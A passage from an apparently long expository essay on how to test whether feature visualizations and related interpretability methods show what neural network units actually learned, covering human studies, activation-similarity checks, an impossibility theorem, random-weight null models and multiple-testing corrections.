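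The two baselines differ, so raw scores from different networks aren't comparable. Colin and colleagues add that the ranking of these two networks reverses once each score is set against its own baseline. That depends on how one does the sum:

| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Original accuracy | 83% | 80% |
| Accuracy with uninformative strong references | 60.0% | 53.6% |
| Gain in percentage points | 23 | 26 |
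| Gain as a share of the possible gain | 57.5% | 56.9% |

Subtracting the control score puts the transformer ahead, but its participants had more room to improve, 46 points against 40. Dividing each gain by that room leaves the networks nearly tied. The control gives good reason to distrust small differences between networks, but it doesn't justify preferring either of these two.

Elimination doesn't overturn the comparison between synthetic images and photographs. It should help in both conditions, although perhaps not equally, since weakly activating photographs are probably easier to read than synthetic images made to activate a unit as little as possible. In the second laboratory experiment, photographs also helped participants more than synthetic images did when no weakly activating reference images were shown.

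### Were the tests fair to synthetic images?

Photographic references have a built-in advantage in these studies because the query images are also photographs, with similar backgrounds, lighting and typical combinations of objects. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mostly want to know how a network behaves on natural images, and that a method said to isolate the cause of a response should be useful for such images.

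The reply is convincing if the aim is to predict which photographs will activate channel 88, because the best references are then whichever give the best predictions, even if people are partly relying on the lawn. It is less convincing if the aim is to find what causes the channel to activate. The photographs lost their advantage when both query images showed the same scene, and it is hard to tell whether this happened because shared backgrounds had been helping or because the task was too insensitive to detect any difference. The results with blurred exemplars suggest that it may have been too insensitive.

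The early studies tested only the 2017 techniques, which work badly on newer networks. In 2023, Fel and colleagues gave 174 participants the task with covered squares, using three networks. People who saw MACO pictures, which have the average frequency content of photographs, chose correctly more often than people who saw pictures from the older techniques. Accuracy with the older pictures did not differ significantly from accuracy with no pictures. The vision transformer was harder to predict than the two convolutional networks, whichever pictures people saw.

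So the complaint is partly justified, and conclusions about the older pictures may not apply to newer ones. But the experiment used only output units, each of which stands for a class such as "white shark". A recognizable picture of a shark makes it much easier to predict what a shark output responds to, and inner units rarely have such an obvious subject. The study also had no group that saw natural exemplars, so we can't tell from it whether MACO images now help people as much as photographs do.

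Görgün and colleagues' later test did use inner neurons, and VITAL scored higher than both MACO and the 2017 techniques. But even the 2017 techniques scored 20 points higher in this test than in the 2021 study with covered squares, so the trials were probably much easier and the two studies' scores aren't comparable. VITAL also copies the statistics of strongly activating photographs, so its images may help partly because they carry some of the same information as natural exemplars.

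### Pointing and describing

By 2026, some researchers were using tasks other than choosing between two images. Colin and colleagues asked some participants to click where a feature was most active in one new photograph, and others to write a short description of the feature. Participants could not do either task by eliminating a wrong option. The study covered sparse-autoencoder features from six vision transformers, and the analysis included about 13,400 answers from 377 people.

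The score for a click runs from 0 to 100, and a spot with average activation gets 50. The median was 86 for the larger of two networks trained on labelled photographs. Four widely used general-purpose networks of the same size scored between 71 and 80. Accuracy on image classification didn't predict these scores, which agrees with the 2023 finding that better networks aren't easier to interpret. Features that were active in a small, well-defined area tended to be easier. (With only six networks, such correlations can't say much about causes.)

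The correct answer is less certain here than in the forced-choice task, because it comes from a heatmap that estimates where the feature is active. When the researchers scored the same clicks with a different kind of heatmap, every network's score fell by between 6 and 14 points. The larger of the two networks trained on labelled photographs still scored highest, but the smaller one dropped below two of the general-purpose networks.

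Confidence again misled people, who felt surest about their descriptions of features from DINOv2, even though it had the lowest click score of the six networks and people's descriptions of its features agreed least. Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026), in *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?*, also report that networks trained on labels do better on the clicking task. All three worked on the larger study, so this does not independently confirm the result.

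The scores on the new tasks don't show whether the feature visualizations helped, because every participant saw a synthetic MACO picture together with nine natural exemplars and heatmaps of those exemplars. The heatmaps alone may have been enough to guide many of the clicks. The main experiment also had no group without references. A score of 50 marks an average spot in the photograph, but such a group might do considerably better by clicking on the most conspicuous object.

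*Efficient coding along the visual hierarchy* (2026) describes a forced-choice experiment with a different baseline, an untrained network with the same architecture as the trained one. Participants see 24 photographs from one end of a channel's range and decide which of two other groups of 24 comes from the same end. They do this for 50 channels of the trained network, and other runs of the experiment use the untrained one. Any score on the untrained network must come from something other than learned features. The experiment uses only photographs, but a condition with synthetic images would be easy to add.

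None of these studies has yet compared the newer synthetic pictures with natural exemplars on randomly chosen inner units, using moderately activating query images and a group that sees no references. Cost is one obstacle. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated in 2023 that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would take more than 200,000 answers and about $25,000. Several groups have tried to automate the task for this reason. Testing a random sample of units would be much cheaper, and Colin and colleagues found in a pilot that 60 units gave almost the same average as 80.

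## Does the network process the synthetic image as it processes real ones?

People predict a unit's responses less well from synthetic images than from photographs, and the viewers may not be the only cause. A synthetic dog and a photographed dog could activate the same unit through different units in earlier layers. The synthetic image would then show one way to activate the unit, but not how photographs activate it. Geirhos and colleagues devised a test for this that compares the network's activations for the two kinds of image layer by layer.

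### How the check works

For this check, researchers must know what should activate a unit without having to interpret a picture. Geirhos and colleagues therefore used the last layer of a classifier, where training assigns each unit to a class, such as "cat".

The researcher makes a synthetic image for the cat unit, which is in the last layer. The researcher then runs this image and photographs of cats and other things through the network, and records the activations in every earlier layer. If the synthetic image contains the paws and ears that the network uses to recognize cats in photographs, it should activate many of the same units in those layers as photographs of cats do.

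Spearman correlation measures how similar two sets of activations are. It ranks the activations within each image and then correlates the ranks. Suppose four units output 9, 4, 1 and 0 for a photograph and 80, 50, 6 and 2 for a synthetic image. The order is the same, so the correlation is 1, although the synthetic image activates all four units far more strongly. (Geirhos and colleagues got the same result with two measures that use the activations themselves instead of their ranks.)

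A raw correlation is hard to judge, because even two photographs of cats differ and even a cat and a pizza have something in common. The check therefore rescales it for each layer:

score = (ρ_syn − ρ_diff) / (ρ_same − ρ_diff)

Here ρ_syn is the average correlation between synthetic images of a class and photographs of that class. For pairs of photographs, the average correlation is ρ_same within a class and ρ_diff between classes. The score is 1 if the synthetic images correlate with photographs of their class as strongly as those photographs correlate with each other, and 0 if they correlate only as strongly as photographs of different classes do. With ρ_same = 0.50, ρ_diff = 0.40 and ρ_syn = 0.42, the score is 0.2.

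Geirhos and colleagues ran the check on Inception-V1, also called GoogLeNet. They chose ten classes at random, made ten synthetic images for each with the 2017 techniques, and left out photographs that the network misclassified. Comparing every pair of photographs in all 138 layers and sub-layers would have taken about 1,800 years, so they compared only a sample.

### The result for Inception-V1

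The score stayed near 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the layers and rose in the last third. So in most layers, a synthetic image of a cat was processed no more like a photo of a cat than a photo of an aeroplane was.

The rise at the end is not very reassuring, because the search maximizes a unit in the last layer and the layers just before it must contain whatever activates that unit, however it got there. The middle layers are better evidence. A synthetic cat could differ from real ones in fine texture without misleading anyone, but *Feature Visualization* describes some units further up the network as responding to parts of objects, and a useful picture of a cat should contain parts of a cat. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualizations don't explain how networks process natural images.

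I think the numbers support something a little weaker, at least for the early layers.

 A photograph of a pizza would also score 0 against cats, and nobody would say that the network processes pizzas abnormally. Early layers respond to edges and colours, which depend little on the class. Tagade and Rumbelow (2023), in *Prototype Generation*, plotted the raw correlations for two networks and found that they lie close together for most layers and separate only near the end. When ρ_same and ρ_diff are almost equal, the formula divides by a tiny number, and a slight change in ρ_syn moves the score a long way. (Geirhos and colleagues dropped layers where the two differed by less than 0.01.)

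But other results from Tagade and Rumbelow suggest that the network does treat these pictures oddly. They used the 2017 techniques to make three pictures for ResNet-18, another classifier. Averaged over all layers, the pictures' correlations with photographs of the right class were 0.33, 0.22 and 0.31. Photographs of the wrong class correlated more strongly with those of the right class, averaging 0.41.

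Some of the difference may come from layout. The largest layer of Inception-V1 outputs 802,816 numbers, one for each channel at each position, and the correlation compares them position by position. Photographers tend to put the subject near the middle, while activation maximization often repeats a motif across the frame. Two images can therefore activate the same channels in different places and correlate poorly. Averaging each channel over its grid before ranking would show how much of the difference comes from layout.

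A reviewer asked whether the synthetic images score badly because they are unlike the training photographs. To test this, Geirhos and colleagues recalculated ρ_same and ρ_diff with two other collections of photographs. ImageNet-V2 has the same classes as ImageNet but is harder for networks, and NINCO contains only objects from outside those classes. ρ_same stayed well above ρ_syn except in the last few layers, so unfamiliarity alone does not explain the low scores in the earlier layers.

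This makes unfamiliar objects an unlikely explanation, but both collections still contain only photographs. Synthetic images also have unusual colours, contrast and repetition, and Geirhos and colleagues accept that they may be further from the training data than NINCO is. The network probably doesn't process an image differently just because it is synthetic. *CoSy* (2024) compared generated images of 50 classes with photographs and found that the output units responded to both in much the same way. But that test covered only the output units, and a feature visualization can strongly activate its output unit while being processed differently from photographs in every earlier layer.

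### Why passing is not enough

Geirhos and colleagues describe the check as necessary but not sufficient. In their example, a network is trained on photographs in which every cow stands on grass, and one of its units responds to the grass but not the cows. If the unit's synthetic image shows realistic cows on grass, the network will process it much like a photograph and the image will pass the check, but a viewer will wrongly conclude that the unit detects cows.

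A picture of grass alone would explain that unit better, but it would probably score lower because it lacks the cow that all the photographs contain. The check gives higher scores to images that resemble whole photographs, while the main argument for synthetic images is that they can leave out whatever the unit doesn't need. A low score is therefore a reason to suspect the interpretation, but it doesn't prove it false.

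Real photographs of the class pass this check automatically, although they have the same weakness. Someone with access to a network can also alter it so that its visualizations mislead viewers while its behaviour on photographs hardly changes.

The original result covers only the last-layer units of one network, and the disputed interpretations mostly concern units in earlier layers. For channel 88, the hypothetical dog-face unit, a researcher could replace the photographs of a class with the channel's natural exemplars, and those of other classes with exemplars of other channels. The score would probably rise just before channel 88, as it did just before the output, but results for output units can't establish that. The method would also fail for a polysemantic unit, such as one that responds to both cats and cars. Its exemplars have little in common, so ρ_same falls towards ρ_diff and the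 score becomes unstable.

### Methods that passed

Tagade and Rumbelow designed their method with the check in mind, after Geirhos and colleagues had released an early version of their paper. It adjusts pixels directly, with a penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels and with random movements. They tested it on 11 classes with 100 photographs each. These are the average correlations over all layers:

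| Compared with the average activations for a class | ResNet-18 | Inception-V1 |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic image of that class | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Photographs of that class | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Photographs of other classes | 0.41 | 0.40 |

With these averages, the formula gives scores of about 1.4 and 1.6, so the synthetic images seem more typical of their class than real photographs are. This is partly because Tagade and Rumbelow compared each image with the average of 100 photographs, whereas Geirhos and colleagues compared images in pairs. Averaging removes backgrounds that vary between photographs, such as a sofa or a garden, so a synthetic image with no particular background can come closer to the average than any single photograph does.

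They also used the check to choose their settings, trying 125 combinations of random movements on the goldfish class and keeping the one with the highest correlation. Goldfish wasn't among the 11 test classes, so they weren't picking the best pictures. But because they tuned the method to raise the correlation, the correlation is no longer independent evidence that the method works.

Predicting how the network will handle new photographs is a better test, and Tagade and Rumbelow made two such predictions. Their picture for "academic gown" showed a light-skinned face, so they predicted that ResNet-18 would recognize gowns more often on lighter-skinned people. It recognized 72.5% of gowns on lighter-skinned people and 60% on darker-skinned people, but with 50 photographs in each group, a gap of that size could easily be chance. They also predicted that a visible face would make the network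 mistake mortarboards for gowns. Accuracy on mortarboards was 92.3% without a face and 70.5% with one. They didn't try to derive the same predictions from pictures that fail the check, so the experiment can't show whether passing the check made the predictions more accurate.

*The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024) asked entrants to find trojans, which are links between a trigger and a class that someone has deliberately trained into a network. Tagade and Rumbelow entered a version of their method, but they had to change what it maximizes because maximizing the class output tended to bring out the strong, ordinary features of the class and hide subtler ones such as the trojans.

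In *Feature Accentuation*, synthetic images made from real photographs pass this test even more clearly. The method changes each photograph to raise the activation of a class output, with a penalty for moving the activations in an early layer away from those of the original. Across 1,751 images from 50 classes, the resulting images correlated better with photographs of the class than those photographs did with each other. The comparison excluded each image's starting photograph because including it would have inflated the correlation.

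The method was always likely to do well on this check, because its penalty limits much the same kind of difference that the check measures. When the experimenters removed the penalty, the similarity fell towards that of ordinary feature visualizations. They also give an example in which the method misleads, where they started from a photograph of an iguana and raised the output for "school bus", which the photograph strongly inhibits. The method added bus-like features, and a viewer could wrongly conclude that the network had detected something like a bus in the iguana.

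Görgün and colleagues developed VITAL, a method that copies activation statistics from real photographs. They drew a two-dimensional map of activations in the second-to-last layer of ResNet-50 for photographs and synthetic images of five dog breeds. VITAL's images lay in the middle of the photographs of the correct breeds, while those made with the 2017 techniques collapsed to one point far from any photograph. Distances on such maps are only a rough guide. Still, the collapse happened near the end of the network, where the score for Inception-V1 had risen, so the result for one network may not apply to another.

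### What the extremes leave open

Even if a picture passes the check and does show the input that most strongly activates the unit, a viewer may learn little from it about how the unit responds to anything else. Geirhos and colleagues proved a theorem to this effect.

The activations of two hypothetical units depend only on x, the share of the image that fur covers. One unit computes f(x) = x and the other g(x) = x⁵⁰. Both output 0 when there is no fur and 1 when fur fills the frame, so activation maximization produces the same picture for both. But when fur covers 90% of the image, f outputs 0.9 and g outputs 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005. The second unit doesn't reach half of its maximum until fur covers 98.6% of the image, so the label "responds to fur" would be wrong about it for almost every photograph of a dog.

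In the theorem, an image is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, and activations also lie between 0 and 1. The viewer receives the images with the lowest and highest activations, along with those two activations, and may use any rule to predict the activation for every other image. Always guessing halfway between the two activations takes no insight, and this guess is never wrong by more than half the difference between them.

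Geirhos and colleagues proved that no rule for predicting a unit's response to an image can guarantee an error smaller than half the range between the unit's two extremes if the viewer knows only those extremes and that the function is a neural network. For any rule and any unit, another possible unit has the same extremes but differs from the rule's prediction by at least that much on some image.

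The proof uses two functions, both with their minimum of 0 at x = 0 and their maximum of 1 at x = 1. One stays at 0 until x = 0.5 and then climbs in a straight line to 1. The other climbs in a straight line to 1 by x = 0.5 and stays there. At x = 0.5 one outputs 0 and the other outputs 1, so any single prediction is wrong by at least half the range for at least one of them. The viewer can't tell whether the activation is nearer the maximum or the minimum. Neural networks can compute both functions exactly.

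More knowledge about the function helps only if it is very restrictive:

| What the viewer knows about the function | Can the viewer predict the activation, even roughly? | Can the viewer tell whether it is nearer the maximum or the minimum? |
|---|---|---|
| It is a neural network, trained or not | No | No |
| It consists of straight pieces | No | No |
| It only rises or only falls | No | No |
| It is convex (it never bulges above a straight line between two of its points) | No | No |
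| Its steepness has a known limit | No | Only if the limit is low |
| It is a weighted sum of several inputs plus a constant | No | No |
| It is a multiple of one input plus a constant | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

A limit on steepness rules out functions such as g, whose slope reaches 50 at x = 1. If the slope cannot exceed 1, the only function that rises from 0 to 1 over this interval is f(x) = x. Networks that resist adversarial changes tend to be less steep. This fits the finding that people learned more from synthetic images generated from such a network than from those generated from an ordinary one.

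The "no" for weighted sums is more surprising, but a two-pixel image shows it. One unit outputs the brightness of the left pixel, and the other outputs 1 minus the brightness of the right pixel. Both units reach their maximum when the left pixel is white and the right pixel is black, and their minimum when the colors are reversed. When both pixels are white, the first unit outputs 1 and the second outputs 0.

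A penalty can solve this problem. If the search subtracts a multiple of the sum of the squared pixel values, and the allowed pixel range is wide enough, the best image for a weighted sum is proportional to its weights. The picture then shows the unit's whole function, up to scale and a constant. Units in a network's first layer compute such weighted sums before the network replaces negative totals with zero, so their pictures are more trustworthy than those of units in deeper layers.

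Geirhos and colleagues looked for evidence of this in real networks, reasoning that simpler units should be easier to interpret. For 84 units of Inception-V1, they started the search from strongly activating photographs and measured how sharply its direction turned between steps. Units with straighter paths in the first few steps were somewhat easier for people to predict (a correlation of −0.36 between the turning angle and people's performance). The correlation weakened when they included all the steps, and another measure of straightness showed almost no correlation (0.02). They call the evidence very preliminary.

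### Does the theorem apply to trained networks?

The theorem describes the worst case, so it shows that misleading units are possible but not that training produces many of them. Geirhos and colleagues point out that their counterexamples are simple functions that a network could easily learn, but they leave open how often networks learn such functions. Answering that would require knowing which functions networks tend to learn when trained on real photographs.

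Borowski and colleagues found that people predict responses above chance, which seems to contradict the theorem. Geirhos and colleagues reply that a viewer's habits can happen to suit a particular unit. But for every such unit, there is another possible unit with the same extremes for which those habits fail, and the viewer can't tell in advance which one the network contains.

This reply is logically correct, but viewers' habits mislead them only if trained networks contain units that don't behave as viewers expect. Above-chance results over hundreds of units suggest that trained networks favour the functions people expect, at least for extreme photographs. The near-chance scores that Zimmermann and colleagues found for less extreme photographs are closer to the problem the theorem raises.

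Tagade and Rumbelow object that every evaluation has this weakness, since two networks can agree on a whole set of test images and differ on the next one. But a random sample of photographs supports an estimate of how often a claim will fail on similar photographs, even though it can't exclude a failure on any particular one. The maximum supports no such estimate, because it is a single point that the search selected for being extreme. Geirhos and colleagues note that their own argument also applies to the five or ten photographs with the strongest activations.

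On the other hand, the theorem sets a stricter standard than most interpretations are meant to meet. An error on any possible image counts, and most possible images are static that no camera would produce. "Channel 88 responds to fur" is normally a claim about photographs, and it can be useful without predicting exact activations.

Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualizations to form hypotheses, not to confirm them. Similarly, *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability* (2026), which visualizes tissue and cancer classes in a pathology network, treats the pictures as concepts specific to one model and dataset rather than faithful reconstructions of how the network decides. A researcher with a hypothesis about fur can then test it by measuring the unit's activation on photographs with different amounts of fur. One photograph that is nine-tenths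 fur would be enough to tell f from g.

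## Would a network that has learned nothing give equally convincing pictures?

Viewers might recognize things in a unit's picture even if training put nothing there. To find out how often this happens, a researcher can make pictures in the same way from a copy of the network with random weights and show them to the same viewers. If those viewers find dog faces just as readily in the copy's pictures, their confidence about channel 88 is no evidence that the channel learned to detect dogs.

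The copy is a null model, meaning a comparison system that lacks the structure the researcher claims to have found.

### Saliency maps that barely changed

The test became well known through work on saliency maps, which mark the pixels that mattered most to a classifier's decision about a photograph. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and redrew the maps at each stage. Maps based on the plain gradient changed a great deal, as they should. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values as it passes the gradient back through the network, showed no change even when every weight was random.

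Some other methods multiply each pixel by its gradient. Suppose three neighbouring pixels in a picture of a handwritten digit have brightness 0, 0 and 0.9, and a random network gives them gradients of 0.3, −0.5 and −0.2. The products are 0, 0 and −0.18, so the pen stroke stands out from the background even though the gradients are meaningless. In maps like these, Adebayo and colleagues could still make out a bird after randomizing several blocks of layers. Only when they took the signs into account had the correlation between the old and new maps dropped to zero almost immediately. They point out that an edge detector, which uses no network, produces very similar pictures.

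Other researchers soon tried to design methods that would pass the test. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) modified a method whose maps had kept the bird's outline under randomization. With the modification, the outline mostly disappeared.

Two papers questioned what the test measures. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome depends on the images. When each image contained two objects, such as a shape and a digit, and networks were trained to name only one of them, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the correct object, and its maps looked different from those of a random network. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) raises the opposite concern, that a map can change for reasons unrelated to what the network had learned, because random weights may make the network's function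 less smooth and its gradients noisier. The result also depends on how the researcher draws the random weights.

The original test can't be applied unchanged to feature visualization. A saliency map starts from a photograph and may stay the same when the weights change, but activation maximization builds its picture from the gradients, so new weights will nearly always give a new picture. *Feature Accentuation* reports a similar test on a photograph of a junco, a small bird. With trained weights, the method pushed the photograph towards the chosen bird class. With some layers randomized, it pushed towards seemingly random targets, and with more layers randomized, it stopped changing the photograph because the penalty outweighed the activation. This shows that the pictures depend on the weights, but not that viewers would find the random network's pictures any less meaningful, which is what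 matters for projection.

### Language features without learning

The most discussed recent result of this kind comes from language models. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They did the same for randomized versions of each model. For every autoencoder, they sampled 100 features and had another language model describe each one from the text that activated it most. That language model then used the description to judge which marked words in a set of passages were marked correctly.

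In the largest model, the scores for trained and randomized versions overlapped at every layer tested. A further control gave every occurrence of a word a new random code, so the network had no consistent way to tell one word from another. This control scored close to chance, which means the test wasn't simply too easy.

This control suggests that the random networks did so well because random weights still turn the same word into similar activations each time, so an autoencoder can find a feature for that word. In one untrained network, a feature's three strongest examples all contained "Fest", as in "Comic Fest". The language model described the feature as parts of proper nouns, surnames or foreign words. "Fest" did activate the feature, but the description made it sound as if the network had learned something about language.

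Heap and colleagues did find a difference when they measured how widely each feature's activation was spread across different words. In random networks, features tended to respond to one word or a few in every layer. In trained networks, the spread grew in later layers, and some features responded to many words and still matched their descriptions. They conclude that a high average score doesn't show that an autoencoder has found something the network learned, but they don't claim that autoencoders find nothing. The gap between trained and random networks was wider for the smaller models, which agrees with earlier work on single-layer transformers.

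Later results partly agree. *SAEBench* (2025) compared trained and untrained versions of a Pythia model with a billion weights. The trained model's features did much better on most tests that use human-labelled concepts, but only slightly better on automatic descriptions. On one test, the untrained model's features scored higher. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) also reported high description scores for features from a GPT-2 with random weights. Those features did not reappear when the autoencoder was retrained from a different random start, so stability is a useful extra check.

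*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) found a clearer difference between trained and random models using a different method, which looks for meaning in a language model's own dimensions instead of training an autoencoder. Trained models' average scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.84, and random models' from 0.60 to 0.68. In two of the three random models, none of 175 features reached the threshold of 0.75, and 11 did in the third. Whether random networks give convincing features therefore depends on the method, so each method needs its own comparison with a random network.

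The researcher can also randomize the autoencoder and leave the network alone. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, fixed some of an autoencoder's weights at random values, or kept them close to their starting values, and trained the rest. These versions scored 0.87 for interpretability against 0.90 for fully trained ones, and 0.73 against 0.72 when the researchers used features to edit what the model knew. The language model had learned a great deal, so this result is about the autoencoder's dictionary of features. Dictionary features give researchers clearer pictures, but clarity alone doesn't show that the autoencoder found the features the network uses.

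### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found places in its brain where the signal tracked the task. The analysis had tested so many places that some would pass by chance, and it had not corrected for this.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability researchers make similar mistakes and should test each finding against explicit null models. In one demonstration, the researchers trained simple classifiers to tell positive from negative film reviews using the activations of BERT, a language model. The classifiers did much better than guessing at every layer of the trained BERT. But at no layer were their results distinguishable from those for 100 randomly initialized copies. When the task was to identify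 parts of speech, such as nouns or verbs, only classifiers using the middle layers did better than those using the random networks.

The revised version of the paper distinguishes several kinds of failure, two of which are important here. Estimation error comes from limited or noisy data, and more images, more raters or a correction for chance can reduce it. Non-identifiability means that several incompatible explanations fit the evidence equally well, so collecting more evidence of the same kind won't show which is right.

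The paper gives an example of a network that copies its input, which is 0 or 1, to two internal nodes, A and B, and outputs 1 if either node is 1. If a researcher disables B, the output is still always correct, so A alone seems to explain it. If the researcher disables A instead, B alone seems to explain it. Repeating these tests, however often, wouldn't show whether A, B or both matter. The researcher needs a different test, such as forcing A to 1 when the input is 0. The output then becomes 1, which wouldn't happen if only B mattered.

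Channel 88 has the same problem. The labels "fur" and "dog faces" both fit a picture of fur with eyes, and both may fit it much better than they fit any picture from a random network. That difference would show that training had an effect, but not which label is right.

### Pictures from untrained image networks

Direct evidence about feature visualizations of random networks is thin. The closest experiment comes from neuroscience. Baek, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, wanted to know whether a brain could respond selectively to faces before it had seen any. They gave AlexNet, an early image classifier, random weights and measured its responses to faces, hands, horns, flowers, chairs and scrambled faces. On average, about 250 of the 43,264 outputs in the last convolutional layer responded significantly more to faces. (They counted each position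 of a channel separately.)

They then made preferred images for these outputs in two ways. One used a generator trained on photographs, which could have supplied realistic shapes by itself. The other added up blurry light and dark spots at random positions, weighting each by how strongly it activated the output. Both methods produced face-like arrangements for the face-selective outputs and flower-like arrangements for the flower-selective ones.

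So a network that has learned nothing can give a picture that looks like a face, even without help from a generator. This result doesn't show how often that would happen, because Baek and colleagues chose these outputs, only 0.6% of the layer, for their response to faces. The resemblance was also partly due to the method, because the researchers measured it against the same 200 faces they had used to choose the outputs. But the outputs also responded more to new sets of faces, so their selectivity wasn't due to chance.

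Other work also suggests that an untrained network can give convincing pictures, but it doesn't establish how often. *A Powerful Generative Model Using Random Weights for the Deep Image Representation* (2016) reproduced the textures of photographs by matching activations in a random network. Methods such as VITAL also copy activation statistics from photographs, so their pictures may look lifelike even if the network has learned very little. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) used software to estimate how well people could predict a unit's responses from its natural exemplars. An untrained network scored above chance, and the score rose sharply during the first pass through the training images.

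None of these experiments had people interpret pictures from a random sample of units without knowing which network the pictures came from.

### A blind comparison

This experiment would be fairly easy to run. The researcher draws 30 units at random from one layer of a trained network and 30 from the same layer of a copy with random weights, and makes a picture for each. Raters see the 60 pictures in mixed order. For each one, they either write what they think the unit detects and how sure they are, or choose "no clear meaning". Zhou and colleagues already hid the visualization method from their raters, so also hiding which network each picture came from would be a small addition.

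Suppose the raters confidently name a meaning for 24 of the 30 trained units and 15 of the 30 random ones. Training seems to have made a difference, though with so few units the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 53 percentage points. But the raters also named a meaning for half of the random units, which had learned nothing. Trained units got a confident meaning only 1.6 times as often as random ones, so a confident meaning is weak evidence about any one unit.

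The content of the answers matters too. The label "dog face" is much better supported than the totals suggest if it appears nine times among the trained units and never among the random ones, but a researcher should hardly trust it if it appears six times among the random ones.

The comparison is fair only if the search works equally well on both networks. With a fixed penalty, a random network may produce blank or shapeless pictures because its activations are small, as happened with the junco. This would give the trained network an unfair advantage. The researcher can reduce this problem by drawing the random weights with the same mean and spread as the trained ones in each layer, as Heap and colleagues did, and by adjusting the penalty separately for each network. Asking raters afterwards to guess which pictures came from the random network is also worthwhile. If they can tell from the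 colours or graininess alone, the blinding has failed.

One random copy may be unusual, so several are better. If m of B random copies score at least as high as the trained network, the p-value is

p = (1 + m) / (B + 1)

If none of 20 copies reaches the trained network's 24 meaningful pictures, p is 1/21, or about 0.048. If one copy does, p doubles to about 0.095. The copies add 600 pictures to rate, though each rater needs to see only some of them.

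The same comparison helps judge a new visualization method. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) presents a method for translating a language model's internal numbers into words. The method gave higher interpretability scores than an older one, but it also raised the scores of randomly generated matrices, so the raw comparison exaggerated the improvement. People rated EnergyDPS 2.92 out of 4 for clarity on average. If it scored 2.7 on a random network, most of that clarity would come from its diffusion model, whereas a score of 1.5 would mean that more of it came from the trained network.

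### Swapping pictures between units

Suppose nearly every picture from a layer has some fur-like texture, and viewers keep writing "animal". The trained network could easily score higher than the random one, even though the pictures reveal almost nothing about how its units differ. To detect this, the researcher can add a second control that keeps the trained network and its pictures but gives some viewers the picture of a different unit, much as the Chapmans paired drawings with unrelated statements.

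The viewers then do the forced-choice task for the target unit. Suppose they are right 75% of the time with the unit's own picture and 70% with a swapped one. Only five percentage points of their accuracy then depended on having the right picture. Most of what they learned was about the layer in general or came from the photographs themselves.

The researcher should swap pictures only between units in the same layer, because viewers can tell a picture of simple edges from a picture of animal parts without learning anything specific about either unit. The researcher should also avoid swapping between units that respond to nearly the same photographs, since the wrong picture would then be almost as good as the right one. Correlating the units' activations over a large set of photographs can identify such pairs.

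The random-weights control removes everything the network learned, while the swapping control removes only the link between a unit and its picture. Supporting the claim that channel 88 in particular learned to detect fur requires both comparisons.

### Testing many units

Suppose a researcher tests 100 units separately and accepts an interpretation whenever p is below 0.05. If all 100 interpretations are worthless, about five will pass by chance. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99%. A paper that showed only those five units and their pictures would look persuasive, despite containing the same mistake as the salmon analysis.

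The problem remains even when some of the interpretations are right. If 20 of the 100 are right and the test detects 80% of those, 16 correct interpretations pass, along with about four of the 80 wrong ones, so about a fifth of the published interpretations are false.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. With 100 units, each needs a p-value below 0.0005. A researcher who gets p-values from random copies of the network would need 1,999 copies just to reach 0.0005, so the correction suits tests based on many photographs better than tests based on many networks.

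Retesting on new images is often more practical. Of five false passes, only about 0.25 would, on average, pass a second independent test at the 5% level. Baek and colleagues used an uncorrected threshold of 0.001 on 43,264 outputs, so about 43 would be expected to pass by luck if none had any preference. Far more passed, and the tests on new faces are better evidence than the original count.

However, Taylor, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) point out in *Go Figure* that strict thresholds in brain imaging hide real effects as well as false ones. They recommend highlighting the results that pass and showing the weaker ones faintly. An interpretability researcher could likewise publish the scores of all 100 units and mark the ones that passed. Readers would then see how many units the researcher tried and whether any only just missed.

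### Structure that needs no training

A reasonable objection is that a network's architecture favours some patterns even when its weights are random, because a convolutional layer compares neighbouring pixels and applies the same weights everywhere. The images also have structure of their own, much of which survives a pass through random weights. A viewer who says that a random unit responds more strongly to bluish images may therefore be right.

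*Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) reports that clusters of activity were easier to interpret than single neurons in a trained network, and that the same gap existed before training. But low-level properties such as colour best predicted the untrained network's responses, whereas object labels were better predictors after training.

The objection is correct, so the researcher can't assume that viewers projected meaning onto all 15 "meaningful" random pictures. To find out how many are projections, the researcher would have to test each description against the random unit's activations on new photographs. A description that passes is true of the unit, though not because of training. That is enough for someone who only wants to know which photographs activate a unit, but someone who claims that the network learned to recognize faces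 must also show that the description holds because of training.

The best null model therefore depends on the claim. These are some options for feature visualization, several of them adapted from the list in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*:

| Comparison | What stays the same | What a clear difference suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights in every layer | Architecture, image prior, viewers' habits | Training made the pictures more meaningful |
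| Random weights in one block of layers | Everything learned in the other layers | Learning in that block matters |
| A network trained on shuffled labels | The photographs and the training procedure | The link between photographs and labels matters |
| A partly trained network | Whatever the network learns early | Later training matters |
| Random mixtures of a layer's units | All the information in the layer | Single units mean more than arbitrary mixtures |
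| Swapped pictures | The trained network and its pictures | The picture is specific to its unit |

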